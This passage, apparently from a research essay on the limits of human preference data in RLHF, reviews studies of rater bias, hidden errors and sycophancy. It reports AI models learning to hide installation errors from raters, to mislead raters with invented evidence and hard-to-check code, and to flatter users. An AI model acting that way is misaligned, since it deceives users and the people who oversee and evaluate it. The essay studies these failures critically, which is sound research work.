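| While reading them | 6 + 0 = 6 | 2 + 3.5 = 5.5 | A |
| In hindsight, counting everything equally | 6 + 0 = 6 | 2 + 7 = 9 | B |

A week ahead, both the reading and its effects are in the future, so the user gives both half weight and prefers B. This user could sincerely ask for frank advice and then vote against it when it arrives. A person who discounted the future at a steady rate would not change their mind as the moment approached.

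This user has no false beliefs, unlike the person who craves cherry pie without knowing about the allergy. The user knows that B is worth 7 later and still votes for A, so more information wouldn't change the vote. If the bias were weaker, and the user counted later effects at more than four-sevenths of their value, they would vote for B even while reading.

Economists mostly accept that a rational person may discount the future. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin argue that this seems natural only because economists look at outcomes from the position of someone about to choose. The total experience an outcome brings is the same no matter when it is added up, so Kahneman and his colleagues see no reason to give its early parts more weight. They also point out that discounting favours actions with immediate benefits and long-term harms, which include many self-destructive habits.

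A paid annotator who compares the same two answers receives neither the 6 nor the 7, because the praise and the savings both go to the user. Present bias should therefore distort users' votes more than annotators'. In this respect, an annotator may be a better judge than the user, despite knowing much less about the user's life.

### How use can rise while users grow worse off

Online platforms faced a version of this problem before chatbots did. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

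Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two selves. One is impulsive and reacts to whatever is on the screen. The other looks ahead, and the model counts only this self's preferences as what the person really wants. The user reads a stream of items, each of which takes up time worth W. At first, each item gives the forward-looking self an average value of v. After each item, this self still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. But each item also has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self, in which case the user automatically moves on to the next one. They call p the "moreishness" of the content.

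On average the forward-looking self wants 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. The user then stays for another p/(1 − p) items, on average, and loses W on each. Adding the two phases gives

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Raising either q or p makes sessions longer, but a higher q increases the benefit (as long as v is greater than W) and a higher p reduces it. The table shows examples with v = 2 and W = 1.

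| Content | p | q | Items per session | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Much harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| At the limit | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

In the last two rows the sessions are equally long, although one user gains 10 and the other gains nothing. The platform in the model wants its users to be well off, but it can't tell these users apart by how long they stay. If p rises slightly above the limit, the forward-looking self expects to lose from each visit and stops coming. As p rises, the average session therefore grows steadily to 10 items and then drops to zero, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to users quitting "cold turkey".

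Moreish content can be good for people if it is also more enjoyable. Suppose that the value of an item is 2 + p instead of 2, with q still at 0.8. The benefit then rises from 5 to about 6.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.55, and falls after that. Session length keeps growing until p is about 0.9, where the average session is between 14 and 15 items and the benefit is zero. A platform that raised p to maximise session length would help its users at first, but it would continue past the point of greatest benefit until they were about to leave.

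This model is theoretical, so it shows that use can diverge from benefit but not how often it does. Ratings also differ from session length because a user has to stop and form an opinion before pressing thumbs-up, so a rating may reflect the forward-looking self's preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a small amount of extra data could help a platform learn what kind of content it has, and ratings might provide that data. But if people rate an answer while still enjoying it, the rating may reflect the impulsive self's preferences too.

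### Whether ratings record preferences at all

Drawing on decades of survey research, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often don't even have a preference when they vote. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave nearly random answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, because the person had no opinion and replied to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. In other cases people construct a preference on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. They may choose one option over another in a direct comparison, then give the other option the higher score.

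To look for this in AI training data, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which the same person had scored the same model's answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of those 14, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers picked these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

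They also used PluriHarms, a dataset for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts, most of them borderline, from 0 to 100. When two prompts made the same request in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points about 17 per cent of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

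Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing the more inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts, but this figure calls for some caution. Their simulation drew five annotators at a time and took the majority view. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts, or about 11 per cent, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11 prompts. The reported figure is close to the percentage you get by adding the two counts. Some labels would also change by chance, because a majority of five is unstable when opinion is nearly even.

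Li and colleagues' measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary across prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. But the researchers deliberately included both mild and severe prompts, so a careful rater who distinguished a worried parent's question from a request for a method would look inconsistent, while someone who gave a harm score of 90 to anything that mentioned self-harm would look consistent. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average.

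A more direct test is to ask people the same question again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, then judged 75 of the pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time, counting a switch to "about the same" as a change. This rose to 74 per cent when they had first rated the answer much better, and fell to 59 per cent when they had rated it slightly better.

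These figures are rough because they come from only ten people. Ignoring ties, we would see 68 per cent if raters leaned towards one answer in each pair and chose it 80 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). That would be a weak preference, but a developer could recover it by collecting many votes. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on weak preferences can be reasonable. They are concerned about errors that extra votes won't remove, such as those that occur when raters all react to the same irrelevant wording.

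Raters may also not know why they voted as they did. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers and then explain the choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report the swap 91 per cent of the time. One of them had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it said that Lucifer is a planet.

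The participants voted before the swap, so Wu's experiment doesn't show that the votes were arbitrary. They also saw the swapped answer on its own, and some may have forgotten a text they had skimmed. But the result gives developers reason to doubt that asking raters for their reasons will reveal why they voted as they did. A rater who picked answer A for its tone might, if asked, fluently explain the choice by citing the answer's business sense.

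### A month of conversations with a friendly AI

Single votes can't show how a preference develops. To study this, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a randomised trial in which 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship, for example by joking, expressing emotion, claiming to have had human experiences and taking a personal interest in the user. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. There were five strengths, from cold and formal (−1) through the unaltered model (0) to very warm (+1), and each participant was assigned only one. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss personal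 and emotional topics or UK politics, with an AI that either remembered earlier conversations or did not. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

After every conversation, participants rated the AI from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. In the first session, people with a relationship-seeking AI (the two warm settings) found it about 11 points more engaging than people with a relationship-avoiding one (the two cold settings). By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings of the warm versions fell by about 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold versions rose by about 0.19. Participants liked moderate warmth best and the strongest setting less. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28 on their scale, on the warm side of neutral.

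By contrast, people found the warm and cold versions equally helpful (the difference was 0.2 points), and this comparison stayed stable over the month. Ratings therefore depend on what people are asked as well as when they are asked. A developer who asked only about helpfulness would have missed the warm version's clear advantage in engagement on the first day.

People grew more attached to the warm versions even as they found them less appealing. Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week whether they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. Sadness was about 6 points higher with relationship-seeking AI. It rose over the month in all groups, but faster in the warm ones, and most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Meanwhile, they felt less understood by the AI. Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and the researchers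 interpret these results as the two diverging. In their classification, 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

Warmth did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being into two scores, one for each kind of health. Warm and cold versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health and 0.04 on social health, neither distinguishable from zero. Relationship-seeking AI put people in a slightly better mood straight after a conversation, but this effect also shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended with marginally worse emotional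 health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

The trial is good evidence that four weeks of a warmer AI brings the average adult no large benefit and, at least at ten minutes a day, no large harm. Feeling sad when a pleasant routine ends isn't necessarily bad for anyone. People's preference for the warm versions shrank, but they still found them more engaging after a month. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences of the kind used in training systematically overstate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour.

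### Whether the fault lies in the timing

A defender of preference data can accept all of this and still argue that people's preferences are a sound guide, but that developers have been collecting them at the wrong time. Kirk and colleagues discovered the drift by asking people for ratings twenty times instead of once. A developer who did the same would have learned that warmth was worth about a third of what it first seemed, and that people come to like a more businesslike AI as they get used to it. In the present-bias example, too, the user prefers B both a week before reading the answers and in hindsight.

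I think this reply is largely right about advice like that in answer B, because people who rate the advice later can consider how the furniture sold. This is why some researchers propose training on feedback that people give in hindsight.

It works less well for an AI companion, because using the product can change what people want. After a month with a relationship-seeking AI, participants were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than those who had used a relationship-avoiding one, by about 6 points out of 100. Among people who had only a single session, the researchers detected no such difference a month later. If the conversations partly produced the later preference, it isn't independent evidence that they were good for the person. Users also can't learn from the month how they would have felt without the AI. To estimate that, Kirk and colleagues compared them with the single-session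 group. People who had spent the month discussing emotional topics were in no better emotional health than that group, while those who had discussed politics were in slightly better emotional health. The researchers had not assigned people to the two groups at random, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. Even in the twentieth session, participants still rated the relationship-seeking versions as more engaging, although these had left them no less lonely.

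## Errors that raters miss

A rater whose preferences are stable and sensible can still choose the worse answer if its faults are hidden. Suppose two models answer questions about tax. Model X writes out its calculations, so raters can easily find its mistakes. Model Y gives little more than a conclusion. X is wrong 20 per cent of the time and raters catch 90 per cent of its errors, while Y is wrong 30 per cent of the time and raters catch 10 per cent of its errors.

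| In 100 answers | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 20 | 30 |
| Errors that raters catch | 18 | 3 |
| Errors that raters miss | 2 | 27 |

X's answers look wrong to raters 18 per cent of the time, and Y's only 3 per cent. If raters pick the answer with no visible error, and choose at random when the two look equally good, Y wins 57.5 per cent of comparisons. Collecting more votes only makes Y's lead more certain. But a user who trusts every answer that looks right will act on 27 wrong answers from Y for every 2 from X.

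Missed errors don't always reverse a ranking. If raters caught the same share of both models' errors, even as little as 10 per cent, X would still rank first. The ranking is wrong here because raters miss a far larger share of Y's errors than of X's. They would have to catch more than 60 per cent of Y's errors to put X first.

### What the rater sees and what the rater assumes

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically for assistants that do part of their work out of the user's sight, a condition it calls partial observability. For example, when ChatGPT searches the web, the user sees the reply but not the pages it drew on, and can still press thumbs-up.

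In their model, s stands for everything that happened and G(s) for how good it was. The rater sees only o, such as a log file, and has to guess the rest. B(s | o) is the probability that the rater gives to s after seeing o. The value of what happened, as far as the rater can tell, is then

V(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s), summed over every s

The probability that the rater chooses one observation over another is a logistic function of the difference in V, as in the Bradley-Terry model. A reward model trained on these choices therefore learns how good things look to the rater, which can differ from how good they are.

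One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide the error messages. Suppose that the installation succeeds half the time and that a success is worth 6. An openly reported failure is worth −2, and a hidden one is worth −4 because the user will struggle to find the cause. When the log shows no message, the rater thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90 per cent chance that it never tried to install the software, which is worth 0. The rater therefore values a hidden failure at 0.1 × (−4) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.4.

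| | Reports errors | Hides errors |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 6 | 6 |
| Failure, true value | −2 | −4 |
| Failure, as the rater sees it | −2 | −0.4 |
| Average true value | 2 | 1 |
| Average value as the rater sees it | 2 | 2.8 |

Training on this rater's choices would teach the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the assistant gains approval by making the rater overestimate the results more than before. The assistant needn't intend to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever earns approval. A rater who thought that more than half of empty logs meant a hidden failure would prefer the assistant that reports errors.

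But suspicion can also mislead raters. In another of their examples, the log is normally empty when an installation succeeds, but the assistant can choose to print a long record instead. Suppose success is worth 6, failure is worth 0, and having to read the long record subtracts 1. A suspicious rater who thinks an empty log has only a 50 per cent chance of meaning success will prefer the long record (5 against 3), even though a success with an empty log is better for the user (6 against 5). The researchers call this overjustification, and compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

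They prove that at least one of these two failures must occur whenever training settles on behaviour that looks best but isn't, compared with behaviour that is best but doesn't look it. The proof is short. Write J for the average true value of a way of behaving, J_obs for its average value as the rater sees it, and E⁺ and E⁻ for the average amounts by which the rater overestimates and underestimates it. Then

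J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

The behaviour that looks best to raters has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the behaviour that is actually best, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either raters overestimate it more, which is deceptive inflation, or they underestimate it less, which is overjustification. For the assistant that hides errors, J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻ = 1 + 1.8 − 0 = 2.8.

The theorem assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that the same events always look the same to the rater. It doesn't show how often or how badly real training goes wrong. A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could sometimes correct for those beliefs. In the example with the silent log, the raters' choices contain enough information to recover the true values. In the example with hidden errors they don't, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors.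 With simulated raters, taking their beliefs into account produced the best behaviour in three out of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. A developer working with real raters would first have to find out what they believe.

### Beliefs about what a model can do

Raters' beliefs about how capable a model is can also change their votes, even when nothing is hidden. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly. But if a rater prefers it on that assumption and the trained car drives clumsily, the car may go off the cliff.

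One experiment tested whether beliefs affect choices by asking people to compare 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and left less room for error. Beforehand, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched no video. The final analysis covered 46 people in each group. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The researchers also counted only the choices that people were extremely confident about, so the effect on ordinary votes may differ.

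According to Dandekar and colleagues, a rater should ideally judge by what the model will be able to do after training. For a simple class of models, they prove that misjudging the value of one action by δ causes a loss of at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each future step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.9, the loss could be up to ten times the misjudgement. In their simulations, accurate beliefs usually worked best, but there were exceptions. When an agent acted at random 10 per cent of the time, training worked better with raters who assumed it never did so (an average return of 3.1) than with raters who knew the true rate (1.5).

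This study of driving didn't measure how beliefs affect judgements of chatbot answers. In a survey of 1,503 US adults, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) found that 70 per cent thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. A rater who knows this can still be unable to identify which answers are wrong.

### Whether RLHF teaches models to mislead raters

If raters reward answers that merely look right, RLHF could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this on two tasks where the researchers could check the answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to decide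 which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train one, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

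| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

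Raters approved of the models more after training, but the models' accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The share of these wrong answers that raters accepted rose by as much as 24.1 percentage points in reading and by 18.3 points in programming. In the first row, raters choosing between two answers ended up wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

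The raters tried at least as hard with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the reading task with both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540). But the trained model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed all the tests that a student wrote, whereas the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often.

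Raters had three minutes for the reading task, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or about 3,700 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Raters therefore had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the experiment's code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. During training on the reading task, the reward models saw the question, the two answers and the argument but not the story, so they could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded, not on whether they were true. The model in training saw only the opening of each story. GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a check, judged that 86 to 89 per cent of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to settle the question, so the model could usually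 only guess and then defend its guess. On the programming task, the experiment's code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

They also repeated the simulated part of the reading experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes. With the original code, they reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model that could handle longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70 per cent during training, but had stayed near 50 per cent in the original experiment.

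Part of this reversal is still unexplained. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and prompts but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as reward rose. So the full text accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, but either the newer model or the new prompts must have removed the original decline. They lacked the computing power to find out which. They also did not repeat the human-rater study, the reading experiment with the other reward model, or the full programming experiment. A model that became more persuasive but no more accurate would still mislead people, and only a study with human raters could detect that.

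Wen and colleagues responded that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They argued that the deception was still unintended, since they hadn't told the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They also said that cutting off long inputs is common in widely used training software, though the leading companies may have enough computing power to avoid it.

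This defence is reasonable for the reward model but weaker for the model in training. Real raters often can't check a source, so a reward model that never sees one is an extreme version of a real problem. But a developer who wanted correct answers would not usually hide the evidence from the model that has to give them. Nobody has disputed that these raters accepted more wrong answers from the model after training, but the experiment no longer supports the claim that standard RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how often models act on it.

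### How many errors people catch

More recent studies measure how well people check AI output without first training a model to please them. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 online workers to check sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, using web searches. Across 1,918 sentences, individual workers agreed with high-quality reference ratings 75.1 per cent of the time. The workers' majority view agreed with them 80.6 per cent of the time, and an AI system built for the task did so 87.7 per cent of the time.

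The small gain from majority voting suggests that raters tend to miss the same things. Each sentence had 5.5 ratings on average. If five raters were each right 75 per cent of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 90 per cent of the time. The actual majority was right less often because many raters misjudged some of the same sentences.

People who know the subject can miss errors too. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports a study in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained significant errors, and one of these described a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. At least 65 per cent of the doctors missed each error, and only one doctor caught all four. Yet 95 per cent said the drafts were helpful and 90 per cent said they trusted the AI's performance.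 A developer relying on these doctors' ratings would have had little warning of the errors.

Two trials tested doctors who had been trained to use AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors with 20 hours of this training diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult advice from GPT-4o. About 70 per cent consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 per cent for their reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those whose advice had no planted errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in half the cases. Doctors scored 7.6 points higher when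 they saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light warning that showed how reliable three other models had rated each piece of advice.

These studies measure different things. The 75.1 per cent in Jain's experiment includes true sentences that workers correctly accepted, so it isn't the share of errors they caught. The doctors were treating fictional patients or answering messages, whereas annotators are paid to look for faults. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than a model's own errors. None of the studies shows how many errors professional annotators miss when they compare answers for a leading AI company.

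### Annotators with more time and better tools

Developers can reply that trained annotators are better judges than hurried readers or casual users. An annotator can run the code, look up the source and spend an hour on one answer, and a developer can test annotators and keep the best. Some of the evidence supports this. When Jain and colleagues tested the same pool of workers again after more practice, individual accuracy had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. The traffic-light warnings helped doctors, and AI tools that find evidence or point out flaws can help annotators too. However, practised workers in Jain's study did worse when the tool also showed its own verdict and confidence.

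Experience seems to reduce the problem but not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. An annotator who judges an answer before seeing any other opinion would avoid this influence. But a confident tone in the answer itself can also mislead annotators, as Hosking and colleagues found when they studied how raters judge factual errors.

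The developers' best argument is that training can help users even if raters never get better at finding errors. Suppose a model makes 40 errors in 100 answers, and raters catch 30 of them. Training on their votes removes 27 of those 30 and leaves the 10 hidden errors untouched. The model now makes 13 errors, of which raters catch 3. The share they catch has fallen from 75 to 23 per cent, but users are much better off. They would be worse off only if training also added enough hidden errors to outweigh the visible ones it removed. To find out whether this has happened, a developer needs experts to check some answers without a time limit, because raters' votes can't reveal the errors they missed.

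## The taste for confidence, agreement and polish

Raters who can't fully check an answer still have to choose, and they can always tell how it sounds and looks. Answers tend to win more votes when they sound confident, agree with the user, or are long and neatly laid out.

Each of these preferences can be reasonable. People who know a subject often speak about it confidently, users are often right, and a longer answer may be more helpful. A preference is a bias only when raters favour a feature that doesn't make the answer better. An ideal experiment would change only that feature, but this is hard because a language model prompted to make an answer sound more confident usually changes its content too.

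### Confidence

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) first examined which faults lower a rating. One group of online workers checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, and a different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misreporting what the prompt said lowered it much less.

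This doesn't prove that people care little about accuracy. The people who gave the overall scores may not have noticed the errors, and an invented detail in a product description may not matter much to a reader. First impressions also seem to have affected the error marks. When the researchers showed workers an answer to a different prompt, the workers marked it down for factual accuracy as well as relevance, although they were told to judge the facts separately.

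In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models an extra instruction that the workers couldn't see. One version asked for an authoritative, persuasive answer "as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic", another for a cautious and uncertain one, and two more for simple or complex language. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

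Workers underestimated the rate of factual errors, more so in the assertive texts and less so in the cautious ones. They thought the cautious texts contained more errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex language had no clear effect on how many factual errors the workers reported.

The researchers' own checks separate tone from accuracy reasonably well, although the checkers knew the experiment's purpose. The overall ratings are harder to interpret. Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may simply strike people as more assertive. Some of the cautious answers also deserved low marks. One model, asked how to make sloe gin, said it didn't know much about that and explained how to make regular gin instead.

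According to *The Polite Liar* (2025), preference data rewards fluency and confidence and penalises restraint. The evidence that raters penalise doubt is better than the evidence that they reward certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) counted expressions of certainty and doubt in answers that people had chosen or rejected. The chosen answers didn't contain more expressions of certainty, but raters tended to reject expressions of doubt. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added certainty 0.82 and statements with added doubt −1.86. Training on such scores is more likely to teach a model to leave out doubt than to add certainty. However, the answers that people compared also differed in content, so some hedged answers may have been rejected because they were worse.

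*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) avoids this problem by comparing two copies of the same answer, one ending with a high confidence score and the other with a low one. Reward models consistently favoured the copy with the high score, whether the answer was originally the better or the worse of its pair. Quality can't explain this, because the two copies were otherwise identical. High confidence may suit a good answer, so the results for the worse answers are stronger evidence of bias. But the experiment tested reward models, not people, and assistants seldom end their answers with a confidence score.

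Where a program can check answers, developers can choose how to reward confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) considers models that state a confidence c, from 0 to 1, with each answer. A reward for correctness alone ignores c, so it favours neither overconfidence nor underconfidence, but it also gives the model no reason to report its confidence honestly. Another scheme gives an average reward of

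E(c, p) = [(pk + 1) ln(ck + 1) − ck] / [(k + 1) ln(k + 1) − k]

where p is the chance that the answer is right and k is a positive constant. The reward is highest when c equals p, but overstating confidence costs less than understating it. With k = 10 and a 60 per cent chance of being right, a model that states 80 per cent loses about 0.015, and a model that states 40 per cent loses about 0.022. Training with this reward therefore corrects overconfidence less strongly than underconfidence.

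### Agreement

The best-known evidence that raters like agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The paper analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset in which paid workers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with the other features held constant.

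Together, the features predicted 71.3 per cent of choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthful answers were also chosen more often. GPT-4 judged which answers were truthful, so its errors limit how well the regression can separate the effect of agreement from the effect of truth.

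For a more direct test, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They generated 4,096 sycophantic answers to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, so these answers were unusually persuasive. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored them above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored them below a correction that explained why the user was wrong, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 per cent of the time.

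The 95 per cent figure is weak evidence of a taste for agreement, because the sycophantic answers made a full case and the bare corrections gave no details. Crowdworkers who chose between the sycophantic answers and explained corrections tended to prefer the corrections, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. They couldn't look anything up, and the sycophantic answers agreed with other people's mistaken beliefs, so the workers' wrong choices probably came from trouble spotting errors rather than a liking for flattery.

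Using this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the chosen responses were less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested or repeat a user's mistake. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise a text because the user liked it. It showed some sycophancy before this stage, so earlier training must also have contributed.

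Sycophancy became a commercial problem in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users. Researchers often measured sycophancy as agreement of any kind, including agreement with users who were right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separates warranted from unwarranted agreement. An AI grader, which matched human judgements about 92 per cent of the time, gave users' claims labels such as valid, invalid or contested. It also rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

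They applied the grader to three collections of human votes. The table shows, in percentage points, how often voters preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
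| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many comparisons the two answers were equally agreeable. In the rest, the more agreeable answer won about 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 per cent in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data doesn't support the simple account that votes teach models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. Much of the preference is for answers that agree with users who are right.

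The largest figure in the table is for invalid moral and interpersonal claims on Chatbot Arena. Voters there write their own prompts, whereas HH-RLHF's workers were asked to imagine themselves as the user. People may care more about being agreed with when they ask about their own quarrels. The gap on Chatbot Arena also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. These comparisons don't control for other qualities, so some agreeable answers may have won because they were also fuller or clearer.

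Replacing human voters with AI judges might not solve the problem. In another of the Meta experiments, AI judges graded a small model's answers during training. When their instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. Sycophancy can also increase without further training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average.

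### Polish

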